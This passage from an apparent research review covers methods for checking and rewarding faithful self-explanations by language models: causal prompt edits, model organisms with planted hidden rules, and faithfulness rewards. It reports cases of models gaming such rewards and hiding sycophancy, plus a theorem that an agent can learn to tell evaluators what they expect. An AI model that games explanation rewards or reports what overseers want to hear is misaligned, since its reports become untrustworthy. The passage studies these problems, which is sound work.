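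Re-enactment can fail even when the description is true. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes versions of Qwen 2.5 fine-tuned to respond in a paranoid way. When one was asked whether people were trying to harm it, its answer described a boss who would not speak to it and friends who spread rumours. When the original model was told to "act paranoid", its answer was superficial and included notes that it was only an AI and advice to seek professional help. "It responds as a paranoid person would" was a fair description of the fine-tuned model, but it would have scored badly in re-enactment because the original model's earlier training interfered with the instruction.

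Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models told to act evil, and this comparison has the same weakness. The two groups of models may have differed only because a model plays a persona differently when told to.

A false description can also score well. Telling the old chatbot "You want to stop passengers from writing again" might lead it to offer refunds to angry passengers, even if the new one offers them simply in response to angry words. A capable base model can infer much of the behaviour from a short hint, so a good score partly reflects what it had already learned about how such a character would act.

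### Changing the supposed cause

The most direct test of a claim that c causes behaviour b is to change c and measure

effect = P(b | c as it was) − P(b | c changed).

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that runs such tests on behaviour nobody planted. CHIVE samples 30 answers to each of many thousands of prompts, most from real conversations, and a language model picks out unexpected behaviour. An agent then proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edited prompts. A separate judge checks whether the results support the explanation. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars.

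In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a program with the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplied a random fraction by its first input, rounded down and added the second. With inputs of 10 and 2 it returned numbers from 2 to 11, but 26 of Gemma's 30 answers gave the range as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in one of 30 answers, a drop of 83 percentage points. The mistake returned with the names `upper` and `lower`, but not with `multiplier` and `offset`. Gemma had evidently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

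The other names matter because a single edit usually changes several things. If the railway rewrites the angry complaint about coffee in a calm tone and the offer of a refund disappears, the cause might be the anger, the capital letters or the length of the message. Further edits can separate these. The result is also ambiguous if the offer remains. If either anger or the word "complaint" is enough to produce the offer, removing only one of them changes nothing, although both are causes.

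Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits. They do not treat the written explanations as correct answers, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They also limit their claims to behaviour. Renaming the inputs shows which part of the prompt mattered, but not what happened inside Gemma or which training data led it to rely on such names.

Testing a claim about the network requires changing something inside it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the sentences that GPT-4 had written about GPT-2's neurons. It checked whether each neuron responded to all the texts that its sentence covered and to no others, and whether changing the neuron changed how the network handled the concept in the sentence. Even the sentences in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal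 effect of the kind described. Testing a claim about training requires changing the training, as Goodfire's researchers did when they altered the examples that mentioned goblins and trained the model again. Retraining is the most expensive intervention, and for a large model it is often too expensive to repeat for every sentence in a description.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

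A method's score on planted behaviours matters only if the method also finds behaviour that arises by accident. Narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces, which is one reason to expect planted behaviour to be easier to find. But planting can damage a model in ways that make its behaviour harder to find.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published model organisms, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Their training had rewarded a bare "yes" or "no", and one gave no reason when asked to explain its decision. On a test of conversation, the organisms averaged 86% of the original model's score. Wang and colleagues retrained them with direct preference optimisation, which restored much of the lost ability. Where general ability improved most, the logit lens became more useful for recovering the hidden rule.

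They found a similar pattern in 19 organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), in which researchers had planted the same three harmless habits by up to seven methods. Two of the organisms each showed a planted belief about cake baking about 71% of the time. The logit lens showed words related to the belief more often in the one that could still hold an ordinary conversation than in the other, which repeated itself. Across the 19, the rank correlation between general knowledge and how much the lens revealed was 0.76. All were versions of one small model, so the exact figure may be different for larger models.

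Wang and colleagues suggest moving an organism's weights part of the way back towards the original model's:

W = (1 − q) W_base + q W_organism

At q = 1 the organism is unchanged, and at q = 0 the planted behaviour is gone. Values in between can keep most of the behaviour while repairing much of the damage. In medical models with more realistic faults, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman, this method preserved the models' other abilities better than the ordinary training methods did.

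Even a more realistic model organism has a fault that somebody chose. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead asks a fine-tuned model how its behaviour in some category compares with the base model's. Researchers can check the answer by measuring both models on that category, whether or not anyone intended the change.

Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE to test whether tools that work on planted behaviours also help with natural ones. A predicting model read a conversation and a claim, for example that renaming the inputs would change Gemma's answer, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15. The false claims described causes that the agent had chosen to test, so they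 were not obviously wrong.

Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and SAEs have all helped auditors find planted behaviours. Here, predictions made with these tools were no more accurate than predictions made from the conversation alone. This held for two target models and for predicting models from three developers, and it did not change after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the supposed cause and the behaviour but rarely connected them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the true claims.

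In an audit, the auditor has to discover the behaviour, so a tool can help simply by mentioning Russia or chocolate. In this task, Karvonen and colleagues' predicting model was given both the behaviour and a possible cause, so a tool could help only by showing whether the two were connected.

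## Rewarding faithful explanations, and the limits of doing so

Once researchers can score how faithful an explanation is, they can use the score as a reward. Two methods from earlier sections already come close to this. Training rewards natural language autoencoders for descriptions that let a second model rebuild an activation, and the introspection adapter's preference training penalised invented reports. Newer experiments reward a model for faithfully explaining its own behaviour, but most concern the reasons for single decisions, such as why the model chose answer B, rather than descriptions of a whole policy.

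The same way of computing the reward can be used for explanations of whole policies. The reward depends on what the model does when somebody changes the input, so nobody needs to know the right explanation in advance. But explaining single decisions correctly doesn't mean a model can explain its whole policy. The railway's chatbot might correctly say that it offered one refund because the message was angry, and still be unable to say how it treats anger in general or what else it learned.

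### Rewarding a mention only when it matters

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, insert something into a question and see whether the model's answer changes. In their illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says that Jordan wants to be helpful. If Jordan "secretly" stays late, the model might say instead that Jordan wants to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer would mention the secrecy. Let I be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 if it did not, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it does not. The reward is

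r = 1[M = I].

The model earns a point for mentioning an insertion that changed the answer, or for leaving out one that did not. The researchers balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the answer. A model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, therefore averages only 0.5 points.

They trained two eight-billion-parameter models on questions about social situations and about whether one sentence follows from another. Some insertions were random words, mostly adverbs. Others were opinions favouring a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The table shows the correlation between I and M. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, a correlation of 0.66 means that the model is right about whether to mention the insertion 83% of the time.

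| Model and insertion tested | Before training | After training on this kind | The same, on new datasets | After training on the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

Training worked well on familiar questions. On new datasets it worked fully only for Qwen and opinions, and it hardly helped with random words. Training on one kind of insertion helped with the other in only one case, when Llama had learned from opinions and the test used random words. (In their discussion, Cheah and colleagues describe this transfer as running the other way, but their table of results gives only 0.06 for that.)

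A model can also earn the reward by mentioning the inserted word without explaining how it affected the answer. In one example about Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, inserting the word "tutorially" changed Llama's answer to one about making sure the directions were accurate. The trained model's explanation contained "tutorially" and earned the full reward, but nothing in it indicated that the word had made any difference. Its argument that Remy would not worry about accuracy also contradicted the answer.

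*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses a reward that a bare mention is less likely to satisfy. A second model reads the first model's reasoning and must predict how the first would have answered a changed question. In one case, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut and adds that the answer is probably no. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed without giving the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, said that it would adjust its response to the user's view, and answered no. The answer was as sycophantic as before, but a reader could now see this from the reasoning.

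On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced answers that the second model detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement was much smaller for hints against an answer. For Qwen3-235B, a score combining detections and false alarms rose from 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for hints against one. For ordinary changes, such as asking for the least instead of the most, predictions improved by only about two percentage points, and skill with hints did not transfer. This is discouraging for descriptions of whole policies, which have to predict behaviour across such changes.

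### A reward that any text could satisfy

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried to reward reasoning for actually influencing a decision. Their assistant follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right about 13% of the time. The model, Qwen3-8B, can either reason first or decide at once, and the researchers trained the reasoning version with the reward

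r = 1[decision correct] × (1 + λ · dep), with λ = 0.3.

Here dep is 1 if the model's decision changes when its reasoning is cut off partway, and 0 otherwise. The reward is 0 for a wrong decision, 1 for a correct one, and 1.3 for a correct one that depends on the full reasoning.

The flaw arises because this model almost always speaks when it doesn't reason. Suppose it reasons and correctly stays silent. If the researchers cut the reasoning short, the model may speak instead. The decision has then changed, so dep is 1 and the model gets the bonus, even if the reasoning had nothing to do with the conversation.

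To measure this effect, Mendi and Bent replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. Cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing it with filler changed 40.3%. Much of the apparent dependence therefore came from disturbing the format. The 12.6 percentage point difference is evidence that the content also mattered, because keeping the first half of the real reasoning preserved decisions that filler did not.

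The bonus did not increase this difference, which was 12.6 points before training. Over three training runs each, the difference averaged about 8 points with the bonus and 3 points with a reward for correct decisions alone. The three runs without the bonus ranged from −7 to +11 points, so the gap between the two averages could easily be chance. Decisions did not measurably improve either.

The flawed reward may not be the only reason the model did not become more faithful. In the original set-up, all attempts earned the same reward in about 15 out of 16 groups. Such groups provide no training signal for GRPO, so the model may have changed too little. A longer run with more varied attempts had far fewer of these groups and still did not produce better decisions, but Mendi and Bent used it to study the quality of decisions, not faithfulness.

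They recommend rewards that control for the format. For example, a reward could be given only when the model's decision stays the same with half of the real reasoning but changes with filler. A reward for describing a whole policy needs a similar control, such as an equally long description of a different model. Otherwise a reader's predictions might improve just because the reader had something to read.

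### Consistent reasoning in driving models

Foutter and colleagues also chose a reward that cannot fully establish faithfulness, but they did so knowingly. Testing mechanistic faithfulness requires interventions that they consider impractical during training, so they reward behavioural faithfulness, meaning consistency among the parts of the reasoning and the car's path.

They trained a critic called Pinocchio to estimate the probability c that two parts are consistent. It checks five pairs: the camera image and the description of the scene, the description and the justification, the justification and the decision, the decision and the path, and the justification and the path. Apart from a term for correct formatting, the reward is

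r = −(average distance from the human driver's path) + Σ ln c.

If the critic assigns a pair a probability of 1 of being consistent, the penalty is zero, and if it assigns 0.1, the penalty is 2.3. The researchers trained on American driving data and tested on about 20,000 situations from Germany.

| What the reward was for | Consistent on all five pairs | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before reinforcement learning) | 27.7% | 6.12 |
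| An accurate path | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Reasoning that matches an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| An accurate path and Pinocchio's approval | 61.4% | 4.32 |

Pinocchio made the reasoning more consistent but slightly reduced accuracy. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both labelled the critic's training examples and judged the final results, so the model may partly have learned to match Gemini's judgments of consistency. Human annotators usually agreed with Gemini, though less often about whether the justification followed from the scene.

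Another test used Gemini to add dangers, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. One model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up, while the model trained with Pinocchio braked. Foutter and colleagues report that their model gave a suitable response with matching reasoning 1.6 times as often as an established driving model, but the rates were 7.6% and 4.6%, or about five scenes compared with three, which is weak evidence of an advantage. The test also can't establish mechanistic faithfulness, because it changes the image and not the reasoning.

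### Rewarding rules that cover many decisions

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to rewarding descriptions of a whole policy. A model describes, in a rule of two or three sentences, how it handles a type of request, such as requests that encourage hate speech. The rule has to state what the model refuses, what it provides and under what conditions. The model also answers a real request of that type without seeing the rule, and copies of the model acting as judges score whether the answer follows it.

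If the two disagree, training can change either the rule or the behaviour:

L = λ · L_behaviour + (1 − λ) · L_explanation.

At λ = 0, training changes only the rules. Google's Gemini then used the trained rules to write requests that the model, Llama 3.1 8B, should refuse. The model refused 92% of them, compared with 36% when Gemini used the original rules. On a separate set of 400 borderline requests, the original rules had made Gemini's predictions of the model's behavior slightly less accurate. With the trained rules, Gemini corrected 81% of the mistakes it made without them.

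At λ = 1, the model learns to follow its rules. The success rate of harmful requests in a standard test fell from 15% to 0.5%, but the rules became no better at predicting behaviour. In the railway example, λ = 1 would train the chatbot to stop offering refunds for bad coffee, whereas λ = 0 would train it to report that it offers them. A developer who wants to know what earlier training did needs λ = 0. Even then, the success rate of harmful requests fell somewhat, so the developer would also have to check that training the model to describe its behaviour had not changed that behaviour.

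In early attempts, the model often settled on the rule "be safe" for every situation. It may have been following that rule by its own idea of safety, but a reader could not have used the rule to predict when it would refuse. Pres and colleagues reduced the problem by asking for specific conditions and using judges with different ethical views, who would interpret a vague rule differently. The training requests also have to include some that the model refuses and some that it accepts. Qwen3-8B refused so rarely that a vague rule scored as well as a precise one.

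Numerical explanations leave less room for vagueness. In another experiment, a model learned to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For half of the coins, it saw only sequences of flips. At first it could imitate these coins but not report their probabilities. Pres and colleagues then trained it on 40 of these coins, rewarding it for stating probabilities that fitted its own flips. On the other ten, the stated probabilities explained 64% of the variation in the model's flips, about as much as when the researchers trained it on the true probabilities. They didn't need a judge, because a formula can score how well a probability fits a sequence of flips.

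### What rewards for correct answers cannot guarantee

All these rewards depend on answers that somebody can check. The railway can check "I offer refunds to angry passengers" by sending the chatbot angry messages. It has no such test for "I want to help passengers, not just stop them from writing", so it has to rely on the chatbot learning to be honest about this from training on questions that are easier to check.

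Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a limit on this approach. They study an agent that answers questions about the value of a variable Y, such as whether the sun was shining. An answer D is honest if it is the value the agent itself considers most probable:

D = argmax_y P_A(Y = y | what the agent observes),

where P_A is the probability according to the agent's own picture of the world. An evaluator forms a best guess E about Y and rewards the agent when D = E. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

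1. The evaluator makes no mistakes during training.
2. The evaluator would make mistakes in at least one situation outside training.
3. The training is indifferent between agents that perform perfectly in training, so for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

The proof compares two agents. One gives its own best guess about Y, and the other, an "evaluation simulator", gives the answer it expects the evaluator to give. Both are capable enough to be right throughout training, so they give the same answers and earn the same reward. Their answers would differ only where the evaluator would be wrong. Since training could produce either agent, it cannot guarantee an honest one.

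This is the same ambiguity as with the coin at the end of the level, but here it concerns honesty. Even perfect feedback doesn't remove it if the feedback covers only some situations. The outcome is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can predict. Then, under some further technical conditions, every agent that earns the highest possible reward gives the evaluator's answer even when it believes something else.

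The theorem rules out certainty about an agent's honesty, but it doesn't establish how likely dishonesty is. Training might favour honesty, for instance if reporting its own best guess is simpler for an agent than modelling an evaluator. Developers would need evidence that their training does this, and good training scores don't provide it. The theorem also doesn't cover feedback that depends on more than the agent's answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide such feedback, but this would require methods that detect a model's beliefs more reliably than current ones do.

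When a model describes its policy, developers can easily check a claim about how it responds to a given message by sending that message. The limit applies more to claims about its motives, or about situations that nobody can safely create. For these claims, a model could learn to tell its developers what they would conclude anyway.

### Rare cases and missing words

Even a perfectly honest model might not be able to fit its policy into a short text. Suppose there are N kinds of message and the policy departs from its general rule on m of them. If the exceptions follow no pattern, picking them out takes about

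log₂ C(N, m)

binary digits, where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of N. For 20,000 exceptions among a million kinds of message, this is about 141,000 digits. A word from a vocabulary of 1,000 can carry about ten, so the description would need at least 14,000 words.

Models seldom learn anything so disorderly. If the chatbot tells every passenger who is about to miss a train that it is safe to cross the tracks, one clause describes all those cases, however rare they are. Getting training to reward that clause is harder. Pres and colleagues used 756 training requests, and a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand requests has a 47% chance of appearing in none of them. They expect their method to miss such behaviour. Longer descriptions can also be wrong in more places, and Cheah and colleagues' models learned to write shorter explanations, especially when they judged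 that an insertion had not mattered.

Some of what a model learns may have no name. Friedl and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. They note that without this assumption, it isn't clear what would count as an honest answer about something missing from the agent's picture of the world. The opposite case, in which a model relies on a distinction that people have never drawn, matters more for descriptions of training. Researchers could invent a word for the distinction and explain it with examples, or describe it with numbers, as with the coins. Rewarding explanations could also hide the problem. Pres and colleagues warn that their method may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

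Familiar words can be imprecise too. Mendi and Bent sorted the assistant's stated reasons for speaking into five types, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. Two people who independently labelled 120 pieces of reasoning chose the same label for only 38% of them. A reward for stating the right type would therefore be unreliable here, even if the model could report exactly why it had spoken.

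### Descriptions with known gaps

A description doesn't have to be complete to be useful. The explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested helped readers on average, even though some were misleading. A description can also be valuable because it reveals a bad policy. Pres and colleagues imagine a model that refuses every request that contains the word "bomb" and no others. Anyone who knew this rule could predict which harmless requests the model would refuse and which dangerous ones it would accept.

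The reader also needs to know where the description stops being reliable. "Be safe" gives no indication of this. A better description would state which messages the railway tested, how often the description failed, and which replies it did not explain. If it held for all of n random messages, the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

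After 3,000 messages without a failure, the railway could be fairly confident that the description fails for fewer than one message in a thousand, but only among messages like the ones it tested. If those were all in English and about train journeys, the railway could let the chatbot answer only messages of that kind and pass the rest to staff.
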